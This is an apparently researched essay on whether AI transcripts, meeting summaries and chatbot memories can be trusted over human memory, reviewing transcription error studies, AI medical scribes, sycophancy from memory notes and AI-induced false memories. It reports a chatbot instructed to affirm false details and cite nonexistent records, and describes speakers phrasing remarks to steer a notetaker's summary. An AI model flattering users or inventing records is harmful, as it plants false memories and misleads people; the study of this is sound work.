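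A later attempt to correct a different kind of false memory failed. In *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025), 294 people ticked which of a list of childhood events had happened to them. In the next session, the researchers told them they had ticked five events, including one they had actually said hadn't happened. About 18% now believed that this event had happened or remembered it. Some participants then had training in how to tell where a memory comes from, while others did an unrelated task. Afterwards, about a quarter of each group reported the false event, so the rate had risen and the training had made no difference.

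Bücken and colleagues suggest that such memories may be particularly hard to correct. One plausible reason is that people trusted what they took to be their own earlier answers more than they would have trusted an interviewer or parent. They could have checked those answers against the original questionnaire, but the study was meant to help in criminal cases, where investigators often don't know what happened and have no such document.

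Telling people that something didn't happen may still leave part of the memory behind. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012), people copied some simple actions and later watched a doctored video that appeared to show them doing others. Many came to remember the fake actions. After learning that the video was doctored, people largely stopped believing they had done those actions, but some still had something like a memory of them. If Nadia still pictures herself suggesting the texts after reading the transcript, that image could bring back her old belief once she forgets what she read.

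*Debriefing works* reports a lasting reduction in false memories after a study that showed people fake news stories and then told them the truth. The share of false memories fell from 12% at first to 7.25% at a follow-up. The share also dropped for fake stories that people hadn't seen the first time, so some of the improvement probably came from general caution rather than from correcting a particular memory.

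### What the record has to provide

The record has to cover what the person has forgotten as well as what they remember. If the investors in the second study had checked only the trades they could name, they would have corrected the inflated returns and missed the forgotten losses. The inflated returns account for 4.4 points of an 8-point gap, so correcting them would have closed only about half the gap. Someone who searches a chat log for a conversation they remember has the same problem. Nadia would do better to ask for every discount scheme she has discussed, with its results, than to look up the one she is proud of.

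The record also has to be open when the person decides. If it can't be, results from Zimmermann's announcement group suggest that warning people they will need the information later helps. It may be unwise to leave the checking to them. In the Kenyan study, Müller offered participants the chance to find out how many children they had once said they wanted. Offering money made people who hadn't exceeded that number more likely to look, but had no clear effect on those who had, whose memories were the most likely to need correcting. Walters and Fernbach suggest that brokers display past returns on their trading platforms, so that investors don't have to choose whether to look.

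People must also accept that the record is right. In the first experiment by Metcalfe and Eich, nobody told the students whether the answers they saw were true. After a mistake, they could later recall 58% of the correct answers they had seen, but gave only 48% when asked for the truth. In the second experiment, the researchers told students which answers were true, and the figures were 67% and 66%. The students in the first experiment had remembered some of the corrections without believing them. Nadia could do the same if she suspects that the software put Owen's name on her words, as it sometimes does. She would have less reason to doubt the recording than the transcript.

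Believing the record helps only if the record is accurate. Metcalfe and Eich also found that students who had made a confident mistake remembered a false "correction" about as well as a true one.

A broker's statement is easy to use because it gives one undisputed figure for each trade. Nadia's record is 40 minutes of conversation, and a person or program has to find the right half-minute. For the theatre's annual report, the director could play that half-minute with Nadia and Owen in the room and write down who gets the credit before they leave. If the question comes up again next year, when they decide who should run the new scheme, the director should play the clip again.

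## When an AI record and a memory disagree, which is more likely to be right?

The director can replay the half-minute about the texts only because someone kept the recording. Suppose no one had, and the AI summary says the team agreed to run the discount on Saturdays as well, but Nadia remembers ruling Saturdays out. Which is more likely to be right depends on how often each gets this kind of detail wrong.

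Suppose Owen said "We can't do Saturdays." The speech-recognition software misses the end of "can't" and writes "We can do Saturdays." Nothing in the transcript marks the error, so the language model that writes the summary turns it into "The team agreed to include Saturdays", which also makes one person's remark a group decision. Owen pastes the summary into his chatbot, which saves the note "User's theatre discounts Saturday seats". The mistake now looks like a settled fact, and the note gives no sign that it began with a misheard word.

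### Misheard and invented words

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It counts every error equally. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who says "I was at home". Transcribing this as "I was home" or as "I was not at home" makes one error in four words, so both transcripts score 25%.

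The best systems on a public leaderboard now average about 4.4%, and the top one gets 5–12% on spontaneous speech. Meeting software can do far worse. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) compared seven services, including Zoom, Otter and Google Meet, on videos with fairly clear sound and different accents. Google Meet did worst, with an average of 31%. (The researchers wanted realistic subtitles with plenty of mistakes for an experiment, so they were looking for a bad one.)

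Harrington and her co-authors examined the errors in transcripts of 13 five-minute recordings made by CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper. The speakers were young men from Bradford and Leicester with regional accents. Each had his own microphone in a quiet room, and the researchers cut the recordings so that only one voice remained. This made them easier to transcribe than most meetings, but about 10% of the content was still wrong.

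In 59% of the errors, the software replaced a word or phrase with another, and 88.5% of these substitutions changed the meaning. About half of all substitutions made no sense in context, so a reader has a chance of noticing them. For example, the software wrote "good monkey" for Gurmukhi, the script used for Punjabi. But 26.5% of the substitutions changed the meaning while still making sense and sounding like the original, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". Based on the published counts, that is roughly 210 such errors in a little over an hour of speech, or three a minute. Many were trivial, such as "I don't know that" for "I didn't know that".

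Other errors more directly affect the record of who did what. In 17 places the software swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, for example turning "both of us" into "both of you". It also got "Bradford" right only 12 times out of 16, so a name that is spelled correctly once may be wrong later.

The software also guessed at unclear speech. The researchers couldn't make out 69 stretches, even after several rounds of listening. The software supplied words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. People usually know when they didn't catch something, but nothing in this transcript showed which words were guesses.

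People who check a transcript often miss errors in it. Harrington and colleagues made their reference transcripts by correcting the software's output, and despite their training in phonetics, they missed several errors in the early rounds. In a pilot study they describe, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns.

Figures for social work are scarcer. Coram (2025), a British children's charity, reports transcript accuracy of over 96%, against a target of 85%, in a pilot of Magic Notes, a tool that writes up social workers' visits. It doesn't explain how it measured accuracy. If the figure means that 96% of the words were right, the errors could still include a missing "not", which would reverse the meaning of a sentence. The figure also doesn't cover the next step, in which an OpenAI language model summarises the transcript, according to Newcastle City Council's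 *Magic Notes*.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, has called current evaluation of AI transcription tools "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. The institute's Imogen Parker calls for robust testing and regulation in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026).

### From transcript to summary

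A language model can repair some transcription errors from context, as *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* notes. It has a good chance of correcting "British cars and power", which CrisperWhisper wrote for the energy companies British Gas and NPower. But a wrongly transcribed "We can do Saturdays" makes sense, so the model has no sign of an error. The errors that reach a summary will therefore tend to be believable.

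The model also makes new errors. The most detailed recent count comes from medicine, where "AI scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations and obtained 565 notes. Some consultations were recorded and others scripted, and none involved a real patient. A language model searched each note for possible errors, then two models tried to refute the more important ones, and a third settled disagreements. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived this process.

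Most of the kinds of error that could affect Nadia and Owen turn up in these notes:

| Error | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Plan becomes fact | The patient still has to arrange a heart tracing | The clinic did it today |
| Choice becomes decision | The doctor offers one of two antibiotics | Two prescriptions |
| Question becomes statement | The doctor asks whether a previous doctor explained the risks of aspirin | The doctor explained them in this consultation |
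| Correction disappears | The doctor suggests a thumb splint, then at once changes it to a wrist brace | The patient received the thumb splint |
| Wrong person | The patient's maternal grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had cancer |
| Changed tone | Sudden weight gain is a reason to make contact urgently | It appears under routine booking |
| Omission | The doctor says the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis | Advice, but no diagnosis |
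| Unsupported inference | A telephone call with no physical examination | Findings from an examination |

Some of these errors could be dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another patient gave his name as John Smith, but the note described him as "a 32-year-old woman". Ramnath and colleagues list assumptions about a speaker's gender or race as a separate kind of error.

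They also list outside knowledge that a model adds, including corrections of what a speaker said. Such corrections matter in disputes about what was said at a meeting. If Owen said that the theatre had 300 seats when it has 200, the summary might correct the number to 200. It would then misreport what he said, and Nadia would be right to remember 300.

The scribes had no patient records, which probably made them invent more names and dates than they would in a clinic. Excluding these errors lowers the rate to 24.8%. The standard of review matters much more. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of possible errors that a reviewing model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes were judged to contain an error.

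Two clinicians checked samples without knowing what the models had decided. One, a co-author, upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be real. The strict standard may miss many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error, but the results don't show which explanation is right.

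People's own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same consultations. They also cite a comparison in which 18 human note-takers beat 11 AI scribes on every measure of quality. These comparisons are more useful to a hospital than to Nadia, who took no notes and is relying on her memory a month later.

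*Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested how well three OpenAI models from 2025 summarized 114 meetings. The researchers work for Cisco, which makes the meeting software Webex. A language model split each summary into claims, and two models compared these with a reference list of the meeting's points and decisions. On average, they judged only 55–58% of the claims accurate.

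These accuracy figures may be too low, because language models had also written the reference lists used to check the summaries, and a true claim missing from a list could count as inaccurate. Accuracy was lowest for White House press briefings (42–47%), where the summaries contained about 1.4 claims for every item on the list. It was 70–72% for 22 company meetings, the only ones whose lists people had reviewed, though some of the claims marked wrong there may also have been true.

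The summaries covered 80–94% of the points on the lists. The model that covered the most had the lowest average accuracy, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. An omission would be a smaller problem for Nadia than an error, because a summary that doesn't mention Saturdays neither supports nor contradicts her.

### The officer who became a frog

Software can also transcribe every word correctly but misidentify the source. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported in December 2025 that a program in Heber City, Utah, had used body-camera recordings to draft a police report in which an officer turned into a frog. Sergeant Keel explained that the software had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background.

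Anyone who was there would have remembered this more accurately than the software recorded it, and even people who weren't could tell that the report was wrong. A crime drama on the television would have been more dangerous, because a character's shout of "He's got a knife" might have gone into the report without looking odd to anybody.

The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) describes an earlier version of the frog story, which Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council in late October, before his department's trial had begun. In his version, the report came from West Jordan, where his son-in-law is an officer, the film was something like *Harry Potter*, and a magic book also appeared and granted wishes.

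It seems likelier that one story about AI reporting that a Utah police officer had turned into a frog changed as people retold it than that AI made the same mistake about two officers within a few weeks. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) gives the Heber City version, but it cites FOX 13, so it doesn't count as a second source.

The original draft could settle this, if it still exists. Heber City was testing two programs, Code Four and Draft One, and FOX 13 doesn't specify which one wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* names Draft One, but an AI system wrote that entry. If the entry is right, the draft is probably gone, because The Park Record reports that Draft One doesn't keep original drafts.

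### Errors that side with the user

A misheard word could hurt Nadia's case as easily as help it. The memory a chatbot stores about a user is more likely to favor the user's account, because the chatbot builds it largely from what the user says.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested what happens when the user is wrong. They started with 598 questions that had accepted answers, 398 about science and medicine and 200 about moral choices. The test then ran as follows:

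1. A language model invented a plausible misconception that would lead someone to a wrong answer. For the moral questions, it invented a principle that would justify the wrong choice.
2. Two models acted out a conversation of up to four turns each, in which the "user" expressed the misconception.
3. A commercial memory system turned the conversation into short notes.
4. Another model received the notes and answered the original question.

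The researchers counted how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. They call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of being correct. For comparison, they gave models the full conversation instead of the notes.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Switched on science and medicine | Switched on moral choices |
|---|---|---|
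| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

All five models tested did worse with notes than with the full conversation. The effect was small for factual questions and large for moral choices, though those questions came from a collection that left out controversial principles.

The notes often lost the assistant's side of the conversation. With Mem0, models switched on 43.7% of the moral questions when the assistant had supported the user and 42.1% when it had pushed back, so pushback made almost no difference. With Zep, which kept more of that side, pushback reduced the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. So the systems were good at storing a user's change of mind, but not an objection the user had ignored. When the user had been right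 from the start, the notes helped models correct their own mistakes.

A note such as "User thinks it's fine to read a partner's messages" may accurately record what the user thinks, but it becomes a problem when a model treats it as a reason to agree. Bensal and colleagues measured the later answers, not the accuracy of the notes, and all the conversations were simulated.

They also tried two ways of keeping a record of the assistant's side of the conversation. Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of what both sides had said cut the rate for moral choices from 41.0% to 12.8%. Labelling the assistant's messages as the user's, so that Mem0 would process them, cut it to 20.3%, but the notes then tended to present the assistant's views as the user's own. That would be a poor solution for anyone worried about credit, because Owen's note could list all five of the chatbot's ideas as his own.

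Dash and colleagues' study of real ChatGPT entries is more reassuring about faithfulness, since most entries stayed close to what users had written. But the researchers compared the entries with the user's messages and earlier entries, not with what had happened. If Owen types "I came up with a text-message scheme", an entry repeating this would get the top rating even if someone else had the idea. Earlier entries may also shape later ones. The average overlap in wording rose from 70% to 84% when the comparison included entries from past conversations. One wrong entry could therefore make the next one look well supported.

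More than half of the entries (52%) contained something about the user's state of mind, most often a wish. One man asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted "to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet". He may have wanted that, or he may just have been tired and short of money. A user's memory of what they wanted is better evidence than the entry.

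### Talking to the notetaker

People can also bias a record deliberately. Notetaking software has to find the decisions and tasks in a long conversation, and a speaker can make some of them easy to find. Suppose Nadia ends the call with "So the action item is for me to launch my text-message scheme." This sounds slightly pompous to Owen, but it gives the software a complete sentence containing a task, the person who will do it and, in the word "my", a sign of who invented the scheme. Owen's contribution was a list he read out from another window, which contains none of these.

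This would probably work, although that prediction is based on how such software behaves, not on an experiment. Models can label things as tasks when they aren't. When Zhong and colleagues reviewed a few findings from an automated check of their reference lists, several concerned "action items" that were really reminders, schedule changes or progress updates. The summary might then mention "Nadia's text-message scheme", which would present her claim as a fact.

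If Owen disagrees, a mild "well, sort of" may be left out of the summary, so he would do better to say "I suggested the texts, and I'd like the notes to say so." Talking to the notetaker can be honest. For example, if Owen had added "so no discount on Saturdays", the software would have had another chance to record his meaning correctly.

### The odds in a disagreement

Whether the discount covers Saturdays is a yes-or-no question, so if Nadia and the summary disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *m* be the probability that her memory is wrong and *r* the probability that the record is wrong, and assume for now that the two make their mistakes independently. With *m* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.06, a thousand questions of this kind would come out like this on average:

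| | Record right | Record wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | 752 | 48 |
| **Memory wrong** | 188 | 12 |

They disagree on 188 + 48 = 236 questions, and the record is right on 188 of those, or about 80%. In general:

P(record right, given a disagreement) = (1 − *r*)*m* / [(1 − *r*)*m* + *r*(1 − *m*)]

The numerator is the probability that the record is right and the memory wrong, and the denominator adds the probability of the opposite case. Now suppose that Nadia has an excellent memory for decisions and is wrong only 5% of the time. The result is 0.047 / (0.047 + 0.057), or about 0.45. The summary is still right 94% of the time overall, but when it disagrees with Nadia, it is now slightly more likely than she is to be wrong.

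When a record and a memory disagree, the record is more likely to be right if its error rate, *r*, is lower than the memory's, *m*. The probability that the record is right and the memory wrong is (1 − *r*)*m*, and the probability of the reverse is *r*(1 − *m*). The first is greater when *m* − *rm* > *r* − *rm*, which simplifies to *m* > *r*. If the error rates are equal, the record and the memory are equally likely to be right when they disagree, even if each is right 99% of the time overall.

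Realistic values for *r* are hard to find. One medical note in three was found to contain an error, but each note contains many details, so *r* is lower than one-third. Fox and colleagues estimate that their accepted errors amount to about 265 distinct mistakes in 565 notes. If each note has 30 checkable details (an invented figure), just under 2% of the details are wrong. They also cite a company-affiliated study in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of nearly 13,000 sentences. The Cisco researchers' figures for company meetings would put *r* much higher, at around 30%, if every claim marked inaccurate really was inaccurate.

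This is how often the record would be right in a disagreement:

| | Record wrong 2% of the time | Record wrong 6% | Record wrong 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory wrong 5% of the time** | 72% | 45% | 11% |
| **Memory wrong 20%** | 92% | 80% | 37% |
| **Memory wrong 40%** | 97% | 91% | 61% |

Average error rates are a poor guide to whether the record or the memory is right in a particular case, because both rates depend on the detail in question. Bahrick's students were far better at recalling their As than their Ds. CrisperWhisper got "Bradford" wrong a quarter of the time, far above its average error rate for all words. Someone who has lived in Bradford for years should trust their own memory of having said the name over the transcript.

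A single value for *m* also ignores the direction of memory errors, which matters if people tend to misremember in their own favor. In the experiment by Zindulka and her co-authors, people who had written a sentence themselves claimed the idea behind it 92% of the time when it was theirs and 62% when it was the chatbot's. Suppose half of such ideas come from the chatbot and an AI summary attributes an idea to the wrong source 6% of the time. When a person claims an idea that the summary attributes to the chatbot, the summary is right about 91% of the time, but this falls to about 77% when the person credits the chatbot and the summary credits the person.

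The difference arises because people seldom denied having an idea that they had both thought of and written up. So if Owen insists that the texts weren't his idea when the summary says they were, his account should be taken more seriously than if he were claiming the credit.

### When agreement proves less

Agreement between memory and record can be strong evidence that both are right. In the first table, they agree on 764 questions and are both right on 752 of them, or 98%, while Nadia's memory alone was right 80% of the time. This improvement depends on the two making mistakes independently, so that they are seldom wrong about the same question.

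Now suppose the summary came from Nadia. She told a chatbot about the meeting that evening, and it wrote up what she said. If it copied her account faithfully and her memory hasn't changed since, the summary and her memory will always agree, and both will be right 80% of the time, so the summary adds no evidence beyond her memory.

Many records are only partly independent of the person's own account. If the summary repeats Nadia's account on half of the questions and is independent on the rest, then when the two agree, both are right about 88% of the time. A reader usually can't tell whether a given line is repeated or independent.

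If the chatbot's write-up of Nadia's account contradicts what she remembers a month later, either the chatbot garbled what she said or her memory has changed. If her memory has changed, the write-up is probably the better guide, because she gave the account on the day of the meeting.

A memory and an AI record can be wrong for the same reason, even if neither influenced the other. If Owen mumbled, Nadia may have misheard him and the software may have mis-transcribed him. If Nadia described the scheme as hers throughout the meeting, the summary may repeat her claim, and she may remember it that way too. If she read the summary before anyone asked what she remembered, her agreement with it is weaker evidence that it is right, because she may be repeating what she read.

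For the question about Saturdays, the theatre could look for evidence that doesn't depend on Nadia or the notetaker. The service that sends the texts probably logs when each one goes out. If none went out on the first few Saturdays, Nadia is probably right.

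## Can a wrong AI summary create a false memory?

Nadia questions the line about Saturdays because she remembers ruling them out. If she had forgotten that, she might have believed the summary, and some weeks later she might have remembered agreeing to Saturdays herself. That would be a case of the misinformation effect, which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has studied since the early 1970s. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes one of her first experiments, in which people watched a film of a car accident. The researchers then asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit". A week later, people who had heard "smashed" were more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none.

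Hundreds of studies have followed, and they give good reason to expect a wrong AI summary to have the same effect. The few experiments that have used AI text mostly support this, but it is less clear from them how large the danger is and whether people's memories change or only their answers.

### A police report with mistakes in it

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Nadia's situation. In it, 432 people received an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read an AI-generated police report about it, which was accurate for some and contained misinformation for others. They then took memory tests and rated their impressions of the incident.

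People who had read a wrong report remembered the incident less accurately and judged it differently, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Perhaps this group trusted a police report more, and so compared it less carefully with what they had read the day before. Or the errors may have fitted what they expected. Loftus and colleagues cite evidence that people more readily form false memories that match their existing beliefs.

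The researchers also tested two safeguards. Some participants actively looked for errors in the report, and some watched footage from an officer's body camera. Spearing and colleagues call the safeguards "largely effective" in the journal article, but *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), a conference abstract from the same team, describes "partial protection". Both could be right if the safeguards removed most but not all of the harm. A police force that relies on officers to check AI drafts should probably plan for only partial protection.

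The safeguards also differ in how much they rely on the reader's memory. Someone who looks for errors without footage can catch a wrong weapon only if they remember the right one. With footage, they can correct the error even if they remember nothing about the weapon, provided the camera recorded it.

The participants had only read about the incident, so the experiment tested how one text affects memory of another. Nadia was at her meeting and can remember voices, faces and her own reasoning, which may make her harder to mislead about the parts she cared about. The participants were more like the theatre's director, who knows the meeting only from other people's accounts, or a prosecutor who reads two documents about a case on different days.

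### Reading a summary or discussing it

A summary may be a fairly weak way to mislead someone. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared AI summaries with AI conversations. In the study, 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short unrelated task, the researchers split them into five groups of 36. Two groups read an honest or misleading AI summary of the article, two discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, and one did nothing more. The misleading versions mixed false points with true ones. Everyone then answered whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

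People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that the misleading summary also increased false memories. But *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that this increase was slight and could have been due to chance.

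So this experiment is only weak evidence on whether a wrong summary distorts memory or is harmless. A comparison between two groups of 36 people has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.66, larger than a conventional medium effect, and could easily miss a smaller one. The test also came straight after the summary, when people could still remember the article well. Loftus and colleagues note that misinformation works better when more time has passed since the event, because people are less able to notice that something doesn't match. Spearing and her co-authors, who found a clear effect, had waited a day.

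A conversation may do more damage because a chatbot can repeat the same false point. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment with a film of a burglary in which people were more likely to accept misinformation if they encountered it three times rather than once, and more likely still if it came in different forms, such as text and speech. AI records make such repetition easy. Nadia might read the summary, see "Saturdays" again in a list of tasks, and then ask an assistant what the team decided. If the assistant works from the summary, it will give her the same mistake in new words.

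The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in their answers than any other summary or chatbot did. Some may have noticed that what they had read conflicted with what they had just discussed, without being able to tell which was wrong.

### The chatbot that agreed with everything

In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 2024). After a few minutes of Pac-Man, three of the four groups answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false assumption. One was whether there was a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

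One group answered these questions in an online survey, and another answered them for a scripted chatbot. A third group talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on each answer. The fourth group skipped this step. All four groups then took a 25-question memory test about the video, and most participants took it again a week later. The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted on average.

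| How people met the false details | Accepted in the same session | Accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not before the memory test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is a share of answers, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of users. People in that group accepted an average of 1.82 of the five details.

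GPT-4 made these mistakes because the researchers had instructed it to praise answers that agreed with a false detail and cast doubt on answers that didn't. When one participant said there had been a camera by the car, the chatbot called this correct and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. When another participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this "does not coincide with the records we have" and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. No robber had one, but the participant later reported seeing it. This is the most worrying exchange in the study for anyone interested in AI records, because the chatbot persuaded the participant by citing records that didn't exist.

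The number of false memories in the GPT-4 group hardly changed over the week, and Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be unusually stable. But people who were asked no misleading questions before the first memory test accepted almost twice as many false details a week later as they had in that test, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points. The first test may have partly caused this increase, since a question like "Did you see one of the robbers having a tattoo?" can itself plant the idea of a tattoo.

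Chan and colleagues also report that people in the GPT-4 group were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who were asked no misleading questions (1.02 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3). Much of that gap could just reflect how many people in each group had a false memory at all. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.475 must include people who had no false memories and scored zero.

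So the study is more about leading questions and flattery than about records, but it does suggest that discussing a memory with a chatbot that tends to agree with the user is a poor way to check it.

Pictures can mislead in the same way. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), also from this laboratory, tested 200 people who looked at photographs and later saw them again, either unchanged or altered by AI. In one example from Loftus and colleagues, AI made an unsmiling woman smile. The effect was strongest when the altered photograph was turned into a short video. People who saw these videos had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the original photographs again, according to the MIT Media Lab. An AI tool that cleans up a recording could therefore cause some of the same problems as a wrong summary.

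### Writing an account with AI

Sometimes the person who remembers an event writes the record with an AI system. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Tell Me What I Missed*. Their 28 participants watched a 36-second security video of a confusing incident in a convenience store, in which someone in a helmet walks in, people collapse, a yellow liquid spills and a bottle rolls across the floor. Fifteen minutes after watching it, the participants wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4.

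Thirteen people used unmodified GPT-4, and the other 15 used a version that followed a standard protocol for questioning witnesses. This version asked open questions based on what the person had already written, such as what colour a vehicle was, and avoided leading questions, such as whether the vehicle was red. An hour later, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video.

The two groups scored almost exactly the same, with averages of 24.23 for the ordinary version and 24.20 for the guided one. The test may have been too hard to reveal a difference, because a person who answered "yes" or "no" at random would get about 25 right. (People could also answer "unsure", so a score of 24 doesn't mean that they remembered nothing.)

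People who had used the ordinary version did judge the intruder more harshly, giving an average of 8.15 on a scale from 3 to 21, compared with 10.00 in the guided group (p = .043). Zhou and colleagues think that unguided conversations may make judgements more emotional. But they compared the groups on four opinions, and with that many comparisons a result like this will quite often occur by chance.

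The study had no group that wrote statements unaided, so it can't show whether GPT-4 helped or harmed anyone's memory, or which version changed people's view of the intruder. The ordinary version could have made people harsher, or the guided version could have made them more lenient. The researchers left out this group because they wanted to compare two ways of using the same model and considered it established that language models can distort memory.

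In the guided group, people who felt they had a clear picture of the incident tended to score better on the factual questions (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match). Zhou and colleagues report no such link in the ordinary group, but there, those who felt they had a clear picture were more likely to consider GPT-4's output accurate (0.66). If that holds up, open questions may help witnesses tell what they know from what they don't, while ordinary use leads the most confident witnesses to trust the text most. With 13 people, though, the true value of the 0.66 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the result deserves a larger study.

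Some participants submitted a statement written entirely by GPT-4. A court might mistake such a statement for the witness's own words, and so might the witness when rereading it a year later.

### Mistakes in one's own records

The Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer* describes two experiments by Kevin Cochran, Loftus and others that suggest people may not notice when someone has changed a record of what they themselves said.

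In the first experiment, which had 186 participants according to Scientific American's *Picture this*, people watched a slide show in which a woman's wallet is stolen. They then answered questions about it by choosing points on a scale, such as one of 15 colours for the thief's jacket. The experimenter showed them a report of their answers in which some had been moved four places along the scale, so a light blue jacket might be listed as a different colour. When participants later answered the same questions again, their answers shifted towards the altered ones.

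In the second experiment, people saw a man steal a car radio and picked him out from a line-up of six. The researchers showed some of them a different man from the line-up as if he were their choice, and asked them to explain why they had picked him. Almost half noticed the switch. When those who noticed saw the line-up again later, only 13% changed their choice. Among those who hadn't noticed, more than half did, and most of them picked the man the researchers had shown them.

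Noticing an error may protect people from it, but the people who noticed the switch probably also remembered the thief's face better to begin with, so they would have been more likely to pick the same man again anyway.

Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, altered people's notes instead of their testimony. Students heard about 20 unrelated words and typed each one into a computer file. The screen then went dark for half a minute while they counted backwards by sevens. When the file came back, they used it to report the words they had heard. They did this four times, and on the last round the experimenter secretly added a word while the screen was dark.

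In the first experiment, all 72 students copied out the extra word. Some had their doubts, since 19 of them wrote it down and then put the chance that they had heard it at 0%. In two further experiments, the researchers took the file away and asked the students which words they had heard on the last list:

| Where the word came from | Experiment with 40 students | Experiment with 120 students |
|---|---|---|
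| Heard on the last list | 66% | 70% |
| Added to the file by the experimenter | 60% | 45–50% |
| Heard on the previous list | 40% | 35% |
| Heard on the first list | 16% | 18% |
| Completely new | 2.5% | 4% |

These figures show how often students said a word had been on the last list. In the smaller experiment, they accepted the added word nearly as often as words they had heard. Even when the researchers told them there might be an extra word and asked them to find it, most picked the wrong one.

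The students had seen the added word on the screen, and in the smaller experiment they had copied it out by hand. They mistakenly thought they had also heard it. They made a similar mistake with words from the previous list, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, Risko and colleagues could not clearly distinguish the two error rates. Some students may not have felt that they remembered hearing the added word. They could have inferred that they had heard it because it was in their file, which they believed contained only words they had heard.

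A summary that someone reads shortly after a meeting could work in much the same way. Nadia would remember the idea of Saturday discounts but misremember where she came across it.

### A changed answer or a changed memory?

As with the syringe that became a stun gun, a wrong answer in most of these studies doesn't by itself show that a memory has changed. Suppose 100 people attend a talk in which the speaker mentions a price of £8. Forty remember it, and the other 60 never took it in. When all 100 are asked whether the price was £8 or £5, the 60 guess and half of them are right, which makes 70 correct answers in total.

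Another 100 people attend the same talk and then read a summary that gives the price as £5. Again, 40 remember £8 and stick to it. Of the 60 who don't, half remember the summary and answer £5. The other 30 guess, and 15 get it right, so the group gives only 55 correct answers. The summary has made the group less accurate, although nobody who remembered £8 has forgotten it.

The psychologists McCloskey and Zaragoza raised a version of this objection in the 1980s. In reply, *Fate of memory* (1985) concedes that they may be right about tests that include the false detail as a possible answer. It adds that people might also choose that detail because they think the researchers want them to.

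In *The misinformation effect* (2026), Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues tried to separate such answers from real changes in memory. Their participants watched a car accident staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. In a second session, they read statements from supposed fellow witnesses, some of which named the wrong traffic sign. People who had read about the wrong sign were less likely to choose the right one in a test with two options.

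The researchers then repeated the experiment with four possible answers and had people bet points based on how confident they were. Betting gave people a reason to report what they believed instead of what they thought the researchers wanted. The effect became smaller but did not disappear, so how people choose to answer explains only part of it.

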